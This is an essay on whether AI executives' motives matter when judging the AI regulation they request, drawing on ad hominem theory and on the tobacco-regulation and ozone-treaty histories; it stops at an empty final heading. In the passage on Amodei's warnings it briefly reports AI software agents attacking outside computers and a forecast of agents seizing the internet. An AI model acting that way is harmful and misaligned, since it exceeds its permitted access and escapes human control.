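# Does the sincerity of tech leaders' safety motives matter when evaluating AI regulation?

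## What the question asks and the distinctions it needs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he asked his industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and asked governments to regulate it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, endorsed the idea within days, as did Elon Musk. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax. Others asked what these companies have to gain, a question the Associated Press put at the top of a long report.

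Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, which means regulation that an industry obtains or shapes for its own benefit. The question of motive also comes up in other industries. When a firm asks for rules on its own trade, some people point to the profit in it, and others reply that a rule is good or bad whoever asks for it. The argument can last a long time, partly because the two sides are often judging different things.

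### A claim, a text and a company

Suppose the head of an AI company says that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the legislature should therefore pass a certain bill. A listener has three things to assess. The first is the factual claim that AI is dangerous. The second is the text of the bill, with its definitions, exemptions and penalties. The third is the speaker's company, which people will later have to trust, for instance to report its accidents or run its tests honestly.

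The verdicts on the danger, the bill and the company can differ. The danger may be real and the bill useless against it. A bill that makes companies disclose safety failures might be worth passing even if its sponsor has exaggerated the danger. Someone could also accept that the danger is real and support the bill, but still think this company is the wrong one to hold whatever power the bill leaves it.

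People in the September quarrel split along these lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, accepts the claim but distrusts the people now making it. He told the Associated Press that he fears AI could supercharge the making of bioweapons or lead to nuclear war, and that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will. Dave Karpf, who has analyzed the manifestos of technology executives for years, granted for the sake of argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objected to Amodei setting the pace.

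A company's character is relevant when the company itself is being assessed. The philosopher Gary Jason (2011), in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?*, gives the example of someone who applies to drive a school bus. Checking his driving record is not a fallacy, because the question is whether he should get the job. Jason adds that only facts relevant to the job count, which excludes the applicant's politics. By the same reasoning, a decision about whether to let a company police itself should consider its record of keeping promises but not its founder's manners.

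### Believing the danger and wanting the remedy

Sincerity involves both believing what one says and acting for the reasons one gives. The two usually go together, so it is easy to overlook that a person can do one without the other.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine a panel debate in December 1990 on whether to enforce the United Nations resolutions about Kuwait. A politician says that force may be necessary to maintain international law. A journalist points out that the politician has just bought an enormous quantity of shares in an arms company that would profit from a war. We can add to their story that the politician believes every word he said about international law, but would have stayed at home that evening if he had not owned the shares. He believes in the danger, but the reason he gives for the remedy is not why he is pressing for it.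 Similarly, an AI executive could honestly fear his own technology but ask for a licensing scheme because it would keep competitors out.

Someone can also be sincere about his motive while misstating what he believes. A campaigner who wants a safety law for safety's sake, just as he says, might privately put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred but say one in ten in public, because he thinks only the larger number will get the law passed.

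Evidence for one part is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. When the Associated Press put its question to Anthropic, a spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is correct, and even a hostile article, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, traces Amodei's case for regulation back to his Senate testimony in 2023. This record is decent evidence of belief, since a story invented for a stock market listing in 2026 is unlikely to have begun three years earlier. It is much weaker evidence about why he favours these particular remedies, because he was already running a company in the market they would govern.

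Most real cases are messier than that of the man with the arms shares, because people act from several motives at once. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observed that Amodei is very concerned about all this, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (the company's first public sale of shares). The criticism is fair, but it shows at most that his concern has a limit, not that it is absent. To find out which motive was decisive, we would have to know whether Amodei would ask for the same rules if they cost his company its lead, and whether he would ask for them if he thought the danger was small. The answer to both may be yes. Outsiders can't test either, and Amodei himself may not be able to answer with confidence.

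Self-deception makes leaders' motives even harder to know. Someone whose fortune depends on his product being extraordinarily powerful has a reason to find evidence of its power convincing, and he may not notice that he has it. Someone who sells the chips has a similar reason to find the warnings overblown. Both can be sincere in the first sense, so even proof of their sincerity would not show that their claims are accurate.

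Outsiders can see tech leaders' interests, because shareholdings, a planned listing and campaign spending leave records. Critics infer motives from these interests, and the inference can easily go unnoticed. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seem meant to curry favour with investors before the public offerings. The offerings are a fact, but Rolfes is making an informed guess about the purpose of the calls. Jason is sceptical about reading character in general, and asks how he would know whether his doctor is a just person. He prefers features that a hearer can observe: whether the witness was well placed to see, whether the witness has a stake, and whether anyone else confirms the account.

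### Argument and testimony

In logic textbooks, the genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. McGraw Hill's glossary definition covers only rejecting claims on such grounds, but believing a warning merely because it came from a famous laboratory is the same error. The circumstantial ad hominem is the narrower mistake of rejecting a claim or an argument because of the speaker's interests or situation. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of studies in which industrialists find that pollution at their own factories is within the law. The studies serve the people who paid for them, but they may still be sound, and examining the measurements is the way to find out.

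Krabbe and Walton call an attack based on someone's interests the "bias type." They prefer to reserve "circumstantial" for the charge that a speaker's life contradicts his words, though they concede that textbooks use the term more widely. Both charges are common in the AI debate. "He profits from the rule" is an attack of the bias type, while "he warns about the thing he builds" is circumstantial in their narrower sense.

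Douglas Walton, who spent much of his career studying ad hominem arguments, did not think they are always fallacies. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) discusses a standard example in which a parent tells a child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child dismisses the argument because the parent smokes. If the child means that smoking is therefore harmless, he is mistaken, because pictures of diseased lungs would be the same evidence whoever presented them. If he means only that he doubts the parent's sincerity, he has a point, and she owes him an explanation, such as that nicotine is addictive and she has tried to stop.

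Walton attaches a list of critical questions to this pattern of reasoning, and two of them matter most here. One is whether the speaker's argument depends on his credibility. If the hearer can check the premises and follow the reasoning to the conclusion, it does not, so an attack on the speaker's credibility leaves the argument intact. Testimony does depend on credibility, because the hearer cannot check the statement himself and accepts it on the speaker's word. In such cases, as Jason puts it, "the person is the evidence". The speaker's stake in the outcome then bears on the quality of the evidence, and a cross-examiner is right to bring it up.

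Walton also asks how much the attacker concludes. A fair attack on a witness lowers the weight of what he said but does not establish the opposite. If an engineer with a contract to build a new bridge says that the old one is unsafe, and the town ignores him completely, the town knows only what it knew before he spoke and has not learned that the old bridge is safe.

Warnings about AI tend to mix the two kinds of speech in a single paragraph. Amodei cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's software agents attacked outside computers, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of it that anyone can read. According to Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, he also said that somewhat more capable agents with the same faults could seize the internet within "6 to 12 months". That forecast rests in good part on his own judgement, and readers without access to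 the newest systems have to take some of it on trust. His interests therefore matter somewhat in deciding how far to rely on the forecast, though they have no bearing on whether the July attack happened.

People with a stake in an issue can be criticized whichever side they argue. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out to them. For example, Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company, argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob replies that a coal director would say that. Had she argued that acid rain is a serious problem, her critics could have replied that she helps to cause it. AI executives face the same dilemma. Critics can say they are trying to sell their products if they call them safe, and if they call them dangerous, that they are advertising the products' power, trying to keep competitors out of the market, or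 being hypocrites for building them.

Wilma's seat on the board is worth knowing about, especially if she had not mentioned it, so Krabbe and Walton don't conclude that Bob should have kept quiet. They argue that his attack puts a burden on Wilma, and that it must be one she can meet. She might concede that her view is what one would expect from a coal director, then point to an independent agency's investigation that reached the same result. If Bob won't listen to that either, he is no longer discussing acid rain. The extreme form of the attack, in which nothing the speaker says could count, is called poisoning the well. Krabbe and Walton reject it outright in a discussion meant to settle a question.

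David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that ad hominem is a fallacy at all. He argues that a fallacy has to be a mistake every time, and that people who attack an opponent are seldom trying to prove his conclusion false. Usually they are questioning his standing or pressing him to respond. This is largely a dispute about a label, but Hitchcock's charitable reading is useful. Few of Amodei's critics reason that he stands to profit and AI is therefore harmless. More often they are asking whether to take his word or give him a role, which are fair questions. But the audience may hear more than the critic said. Audrey Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to hearers who recognise that it is irrelevant.

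A listener who cannot check a claim also does better to consult more experts than to judge the speaker's character. Jason imagines a US senator with no scientific training who has to vote on a carbon bill after hearing two climatologists. The senator can't evaluate their arguments, and Jason thinks he is no better able to judge which of them has the right scientific temperament. He should instead call more witnesses, perhaps a dozen, from institutes around the world. This works less well when a handful of companies hold most of the relevant evidence.

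### Two short answers and a test

The first of the two simple answers is that motives are irrelevant, and there are good arguments for it. A law has the same effects whatever the motives of the people who asked for it. Everyone with expert knowledge of an industry, including opponents of regulation, is likely to have some interest in it, so a rule that disqualified interested parties would exclude most of the experts. We can also evaluate regulation without deciding whether its supporters are sincere, which nobody can settle. Financial Express' *AI’s safety reckoning* (2026) found the timing of the warnings suspicious and considered it premature to attribute them to financial pressure, but still supported independent testing and mandatory disclosure of serious safety failures. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, took Amodei's worries at face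 value for a similar reason, because he could look for flaws in the message without rejecting it.

The other answer is to "follow the money". The American Conservative allowed that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, but argued that regulation would benefit large established companies, since newcomers would struggle to meet the burdens. Starting with who benefits is practical because hardly anyone reads a bill clause by clause, and the firms that lobby for it know far better than the public whom it would favor. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. Sinha adds a worry particular to this debate, that a large enough catastrophe justifies any pause, and that the party seeking the pause is the one asserting how large the catastrophe would be.

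Each answer has a weakness that the other avoids. Ignoring motives is safe for a reader who can check the claims and foresee what effects the text will have, but legislators dealing with AI often can't do either. Judging a proposal by who profits from it can justify suspicion in almost any situation. Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so a slowdown might protect its lead. If it were losing, a slowdown would give it time to catch up, and critics could be just as suspicious. Sinha, who doesn't support the plan, points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, which would be odd if the company had captured the government.

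A more useful question is what knowing the motive tells us, in each case, that we could not learn from the text and the evidence. For example, suspicion of a bill's sponsor is a good reason to check whether any clause would burden small companies more than large ones. If a reader finds such a clause, he can weigh it without relying on the suspicion. If he searches properly and finds none, the suspicion should fade.

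The text of a proposal doesn't always settle how a company would act under it. Under Amodei's proposal, as Sinha describes it, a company invites and contracts its own outside evaluator and keeps a "narrow" power to redact what the evaluator reports. Nobody can tell from that wording how the company would use the power if a report threatened a product launch. Knowing its leaders' motives would help, if there were a way to know them. Without that knowledge, a legislature can remove the power to redact.

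## Philip Morris and the US tobacco law of 2009

Outsiders usually have to guess at a company's motives, but anyone can read what executives and lobbyists at Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, wrote to each other while they were asking Congress to regulate the company. A 1998 settlement between the tobacco industry and the attorneys general of 46 US states opened the industry's internal papers to the public.

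In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines, claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that nicotine is a drug. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris had won, but it then spent years urging Congress to give the FDA authority over cigarettes. Congress did so in June 2009. The change of course baffled even people in the industry. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) quotes a competitor's lobbyist who called the company's positions "nuts".

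### What the company's papers show

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched the archive for an explanation. They found more than 18,000 documents, about 3,000 of them relevant, and arranged these by date to trace how the policy developed.

Philip Morris first said publicly that regulation would be good for business because an industry benefits from clear rules. It then paid for 12 focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, and a national poll in March 2001 confirmed this. The core messages chosen in an internal memo were "stability, predictability and uniformity", along with the need to ensure that only informed adults choose to smoke. Philip Morris did admit to self-interest, but it tested which self-interested reasons people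 would find most convincing before settling on them.

Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, gave the board a different account in March 2001. He told the directors that regulation was part of a larger plan to make the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. McDaniel and Malone explain that the company's bad reputation depressed its share price, weakened its political influence and hurt morale. In the March 2001 poll, half of adults had an unfavourable image of the company, but the figure fell to 35 percent once people knew that it supported FDA regulation.

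Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic Congress would. Lawsuits mattered too, since jurors might view a company more favorably if it had asked for oversight. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had reformed.

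The papers also record that Philip Morris would not accept the repeal of a clause in a 1965 law, which courts had read as blocking some kinds of lawsuit against cigarette makers. In early 2000, Senator Bill Frist's staff were drafting an FDA bill that would have repealed the clause. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, reported telling them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any such bill. The company left this condition out when it published its terms for regulation a year later.

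In 2001 Philip Morris favoured two bills, one by Frist and one by Representative Tom Davis, and tried to hide this. Parrish told the Washington Post that the company did not back the Davis bill. Meanwhile its public relations firm appears to have been preparing talking points, an opinion article and letters to colleagues for Davis to use.

Parrish's denial was insincere. The company probably did believe what it said about predictability, since a manufacturer facing decades of litigation has good reason to want settled rules. But predictability was not the main reason Parrish gave the directors, so the company was probably insincere about its motive.

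Most of the relevant documents in the archive date from 2000 and 2001. When McDaniel and Malone searched it in 2004, it held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004. In 2004 the company endorsed a considerably stricter bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, from which the 2009 Act descends. We therefore know a lot about why Philip Morris wanted a law, but much less about why it accepted this one.

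### Rivals and health groups

Philip Morris's competitors thought its motive was market share. NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume* reported in 2007 that some people called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Around then, according to Investor's Business Daily, Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the US market, and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28 percent. Limits on advertising and new products would make those shares harder to change. A Morningstar analyst told NBC News that Reynolds did not want its Camel brand to be stuck at 10 percent. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman called the measure the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades.

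McDaniel and Malone found few signs that market share motivated Philip Morris. Rivals come up mainly as useful opponents. One company lawyer told a congressman that the other manufacturers' opposition was good because it would keep the bill from looking "pro-tobacco". Executives may still have had Camel in mind, since a company might not write such thoughts down, or the researchers' search terms might have missed the files. But critics who were right to be suspicious may have picked the wrong motive, or a secondary one. Reynolds also had a stake, and its complaint was no more disinterested than Philip Morris's support.

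Many of the largest health organisations also supported the bill, including the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. In June 2001 they had attacked the Davis bill because it barred the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable. They argued that if the agency ordered a change in ingredients and smoking then fell slightly, a company could cite the fall as proof that the cigarettes now tasted bad. But in 2004 they supported the Kennedy-DeWine bill, which the Congressional Research Service (2004) described as the product of months of negotiation between the interests of public health groups and those of Philip Morris. Philip Morris supported both bills, so the health groups evidently cared more about a bill's clauses than about who else was in favour.

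They argued that there was no alternative. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids noted in its *Testimony Before Senate HELP Committee in Support of FDA Regulation* that the Supreme Court had decided that only Congress could grant the FDA authority over tobacco. Smoking was killing over 400,000 Americans a year, and the groups believed that no bill would pass without a compromise with the industry.

Others in public health disagreed. Ruth Malone, one of the two researchers who had read the company's papers, urged caution in a UCSF press release (2005) about "any FDA bill that is palatable to the world's largest tobacco company". She also worried that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. In the company's own research, 63 percent of the public agreed that it would. The FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, gave a similar warning in 2007, while his predecessor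 David Kessler endorsed the bill. The 63 percent figure is a reason for concern about the law regardless of who supports it.

### The public choice account

Economists already had an explanation for companies that ask for rules. Public choice theory assumes that voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests in politics too, and George Stigler applied that assumption to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that a government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as paying subsidies, keeping newcomers out, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. The companies are few and each has a lot to gain, so they organise. The cost is spread over millions of customers, who each lose too little for it to be worth following what the legislature does.

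Barker finds the same pattern in the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers protested railroad charges. He says the railroads first resisted regulation, then decided it was inevitable and worked to shape it. He relies on the historian Gabriel Kolko, whose thesis was controversial when it appeared. Richard Stone, who wrote a history of the commission, says more cautiously that at least some railroads may have seen regulation as a way to control competition.

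Stigler's theory mostly leaves out people who want a rule for decent reasons. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulation, included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example is the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, once common in the American South. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for one day a week. Politicians can cite the Baptists' reasons in public while quietly taking the bootleggers' money, and the two groups never have to meet.

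The tobacco coalition closely resembles the one between bootleggers and Baptists, except that bootleggers stay out of sight and Philip Morris wanted its association with health organisations to be public. After the 2004 bill failed, a Philip Morris executive told a public meeting that the company had "partnered" with the leading health organisations. The organisations wrote to the company to demand that it stop saying so.

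A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose the largest firm in an industry would have to spend $10 million to comply with a safety rule. A smaller rival can't afford to comply and closes, which is worth $15 million to the large firm in extra sales and higher prices. The large firm gains $5 million overall, so it supports the rule. Its support is evidence that the rule is profitable for it, but not of how much harm the rule prevents, because the firm didn't include that harm in its calculation.

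Suppose the rival's owners and the industry's customers together lose 30. If the rule prevents injuries worth 200, society gains 175 (200 plus the firm's 5, minus 30), and the legislature should pass it. If it prevents injuries worth only 2, society loses 23. The large firm would lobby for the rule, and the rival would fight it, equally hard in both cases.

The legislature might find a way to redraft the rule so that the rival can survive and customers are just as safe. The large firm would then pay 10 and gain nothing. If it lost interest in the rule, everyone would learn what it had wanted, but the rule would still prevent as much harm as before.

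A firm may also accept a costly rule because it expects a worse one. If it believes a later legislature will impose a rule costing 40, it will gladly pay 10 now, even if no rival suffers. This explanation fits the papers from 2001 better than the monopoly story does, because Philip Morris's executives thought that regulation was inevitable and that delay would make it harsher. The company would support the law in either case, so its support alone doesn't show which explanation is true. The same ambiguity affects critics' current charges of regulatory capture against AI companies.

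### What Congress passed

One of the most valuable provisions for existing brands in the US *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) lets cigarettes that were on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 stay on sale without review. An earlier version of the bill entered the House that day. The maker of anything newer has to satisfy the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market, meaning that it has the same characteristics or raises no different questions of public health. Otherwise the maker must apply for a full review, and the agency must refuse unless the applicant shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Marlboro would struggle to pass that test but is exempt because it was already on sale in 2007.

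The cut-off date protected incumbents, including Camel as well as Marlboro, though the market leader gains most when market shares stay fixed. The review of new products protects health by stopping companies from introducing cigarettes that would draw in new smokers, but it can also keep out less harmful products. Lorillard, another manufacturer, told CSP Daily News that the bill would create insurmountable barriers to reduced-harm products. Lorillard had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern became more pressing in 2016, when the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. E-cigarettes introduced after the cut-off date need the agency's permission, which is not required for cigarettes already on sale at the 2007 cut-off.

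The Act protected health by banning cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry, clove and chocolate, but it exempted menthol, which protected sales. Menthol accounts for about 70 percent of the cigarettes that African Americans smoke, according to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009). The difference hurt foreign producers most. Indonesia, which exported clove cigarettes to the United States, complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2012, because the ban treated its product worse than American menthol cigarettes. Yet the exemption also greatly helped Lorillard, which was complaining about the bill and owned Newport, the leading menthol brand. The Act still left the FDA free to restrict menthol later. The agency proposed a ban in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

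Advertising limits are harder to classify. The Act put into force the limits on marketing to young people that the FDA had written in 1996, and let the agency go further where the First Amendment allows. Such limits entrench famous brands, because smaller ones can't use advertising to become better known. But cigarette companies also use advertising to find new smokers. Congress noted in the Act that more than 80 percent of young smokers used three heavily marketed brands, compared with 54 percent of adults aged 26 and over. Limits on advertising could therefore protect Philip Morris from competition by Reynolds while making it harder for Philip Morris to recruit teenagers.

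Manufacturers pay for the regulation through fees, which the Act divides according to their sales, so the largest company pays the most. The fees protected health by giving the FDA money for the work, which partly addresses Barker's worry that the job would overwhelm an already struggling agency. Glantz and colleagues point out, however, that the fees stop rising with inflation after 2019. Companies with fewer than 350 employees got extra years to meet the testing and manufacturing rules, as well as an FDA office to help them comply. A law that simply served the largest firm would not have included such relief, though Reynolds was far too big to qualify for it.

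Other clauses protected the whole industry. The law barred the FDA from banning cigarettes, reducing their nicotine to zero, requiring a prescription for them or raising the minimum age above 18. Glantz and colleagues didn't regard the first three as serious obstacles. They were more troubled that the FDA has to consider whether a new standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market, because either question could keep the rule in court for years. They also objected to giving growers and manufacturers seats on the scientific advisory committee. Those members can't vote, but in 2006 a federal judge had found that the industry used its seats on an earlier government panel to obstruct research.

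### Smoking and market shares afterwards

According to surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20.6 percent of American adults smoked in 2009, about 14 percent in 2019 and under 12 percent in 2022. The Act does not account for the whole decline. Smoking had been falling for decades, and in April 2009, two months before the Act, the federal tax on a pack rose from 39 cents to $1.01. States were also banning smoking in restaurants and bars, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. Because the Act applied nationwide, its effect can't be measured by comparing states with and without it. Picture warnings, one of its strongest measures, played no part in the first decade's decline, because a federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first set in 2012 and packs continued to be sold without them.

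Philip Morris had about half of the US cigarette market in 2009 and still had about half ten years later, according to its parent company's annual reports. We would expect this from the Morningstar analyst's remark about a stopped clock. But the company also had roughly half the market before the Act, so its lead might have lasted without help from Congress. The market had also become much smaller by the end of the decade, so the health groups and the "Marlboro Monopoly" critics could both claim to have been right.

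### What the motive predicted

A better test of the motive is to compare the terms Philip Morris wanted in 2000 and 2001 with the law it supported in 2009.

| Subject | Philip Morris's terms, 2000–2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | The FDA may not eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit on the FDA's standards |
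| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Pictures too, on the top half of the front and back |
| "Light" and similar words | Companies may keep them | Companies had to drop them by July 2010 |
| Reduced-risk cigarettes | Judge them by the benefit to the individual smoker | Judge them by the effect on the whole population |
| Advertising | Limits on what children see, few on marketing to adults | Limits as far as the First Amendment allows, and states may add their own |
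| Lawsuits | Keep the protection of 1965 | The new rules leave state product liability law as it was |

Philip Morris got what it wanted on nicotine and largely on lawsuits, the issues that threatened its survival. It lost on the others, in some cases badly. ISHN's *Fact sheet* (2009) lists the end of "light" cigarettes and the larger warnings among the law's main measures, and the company had resisted both. Anyone who knew its motives in 2001 could have predicted that the law would leave cigarettes legal, addictive and profitable, but probably not that it would require picture warnings or give states new powers. They also would not have learned about the cut-off date, which is not among the terms that McDaniel and Malone report. A reader of the bill could find that date without knowing the company's motives.

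Suspicion could also mislead. McDaniel and Malone noticed that the 2004 bill Philip Morris endorsed was much tougher than the ones it had favoured before, and thought the company probably knew the bill would fail. They may have been right about 2004, but Philip Morris endorsed the bill again in 2009, when it was likely to pass.

The papers would have been most useful to someone drafting the clause on what companies may tell their customers. If Philip Morris wanted regulation to make itself look respectable, the obvious precaution was to stop it from using the FDA's name to sell cigarettes. The Act forbids manufacturers from suggesting to consumers that the FDA endorses a product, or that a product is less harmful because the FDA regulates it. When the head of Philip Morris's parent company endorsed the bill, he expressed reservations about limits on what manufacturers could say, and Glantz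 and colleagues suspect he meant this clause. The clause could not stop the company from taking credit for supporting the law.

Opponents of the bill often treated the company's support as proof of capture. The Cato Institute published an article claiming that Philip Morris employees had written large parts of the bill, and Barker advised Congress to wait until it could pass a law without heavy industry influence. The papers partly support the charge about drafting, since the company's lawyers wrote model legislation around 2001 and the company supplied members of Congress with wording. But the law omits much of what the company asked for then.

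In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), editors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars have been too quick to diagnose capture. An industry's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, because a rule can benefit both a company and the public. They ask for an account of what the public interest required, evidence that the policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry intended this and helped to bring it about. Intent is usually hard to prove, but Philip Morris's own papers supply much of the evidence for it, at least for the early years. It is harder to show that the final law was worse for the public than it would otherwise have been.

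Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely different system, from weak capture, in which the industry's influence makes a rule worse but the rule still does some good. The cut-off date and the industry's seats on the advisory committee make weak capture a reasonable description of the 2009 Act. Strong capture is less plausible, because without the Act the FDA would have had no authority over cigarettes unless Congress had been ready to pass something better. Glantz and colleagues thought Congress might have been ready. The Act's main terms dated from a time when Republicans seemed likely to control Washington for years, but the 2008 election had given health advocates a friendlier president and Congress. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and its allies had watched earlier bills fail, and they accepted the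 law they could get.

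## DuPont and the treaty to protect the ozone layer

Some public health advocates thought the tobacco law conceded too much to the industry. Far fewer people regret the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though it too had the support of the largest company it regulated, DuPont. The American chemical manufacturer had about a quarter of the world market in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, non-toxic compounds used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards.

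### From opposition to a promised phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

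DuPont wanted years of research before any new rules. It also promised, in advertisements and before Congress, to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's strategy, recounts that DuPont was meanwhile warning about the 200,000 American jobs connected with CFCs. Consumers turned against spray cans anyway, and in 1978 US agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith's (1998) study of the ethics of its conduct. European manufacturers kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

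When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend the controls to other uses, DuPont helped found a trade association to oppose the plan. The science then seemed to shift in DuPont's favor, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers agreed that production should stay at its existing level. That September DuPont published a statement supporting an international limit. The company still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but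 it now thought a limit prudent because scientists might need decades to identify a safe rate of growth.

A year later, the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to honour its old promise and stop production. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the company stood by the promise but that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely but gave no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will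 Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

### Profit, science and expected regulation

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute much of this change to profit. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. The substitutes were difficult to make, so DuPont would have few competitors, and it expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, and only governments could take CFCs off the market.

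Customers could afford the increase. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contains $3 worth of coolant. Even at ten times the price, the new coolant adds only $27 to the cost. A manufacturer can pass that on to the buyer without losing many sales.

But most of these facts were already true in 1980, when DuPont was organising the opposition. CFCs were barely profitable then, and the company had already identified possible substitutes. By 1986 the ozone hole had appeared, production was growing again, and EPA officials were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the head of the trade association believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already seen the United States regulate alone while European companies did not have to follow, and a treaty would bind those companies too. Maxwell and Briscoe count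 the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation among the causes, so their explanation is less cynical than their title suggests.

Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects a cruder version of the profit story, in which DuPont already had a substitute and wanted a ban in order to sell it. European producers suspected this at the time. In comments quoted in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), Parson calls the idea that DuPont had a substitute ready "simply wrong". The post also includes the argument that the crucial technical advances came only after the political decision to cut CFCs by half. An anniversary article in Dialogue Earth disputes the usual view that political action led to the substitutes.

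The disagreement depends partly on what counts as having a substitute. DuPont had published a list of promising compounds in 1980, but in 1986 it estimated that finishing toxicity tests, building factories and adapting equipment would take about five years, given the right incentives. Smith's figures also fit Parson's view. Until 1988, DuPont spent less than half as much on substitute research, relative to sales, as it spent on research across the company. If it had expected substitutes to bring large profits quickly, it would probably have spent more.

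The risk of lawsuits may also have influenced DuPont. It had publicly promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed they were harmful, and one of its scientists sat on the panel that produced that evidence. If DuPont had kept making them, a lawyer for skin cancer patients could have cited that promise in court.

DuPont's officials said that science alone drove the decision of March 1988. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, testified that nobody discussed the financial effect that week. This could be literally true, because CFCs made up only about 2 percent of the company's sales, and Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had already accepted in 1986 that the future lay in substitutes. Heckert's letter is some evidence against their view that the matter was settled by then. The profits available from substitutes barely changed between 4 and 24 March, while the evidence of ozone loss became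 much stronger. But DuPont's managers also knew that stronger evidence would bring stricter rules, and the vice president for external affairs wanted to announce first and get most of the credit. We can be fairly confident that the new findings changed the decision, but it is much harder to say whether the managers acted out of conscience or because they expected stricter regulation.

### What the treaty achieved

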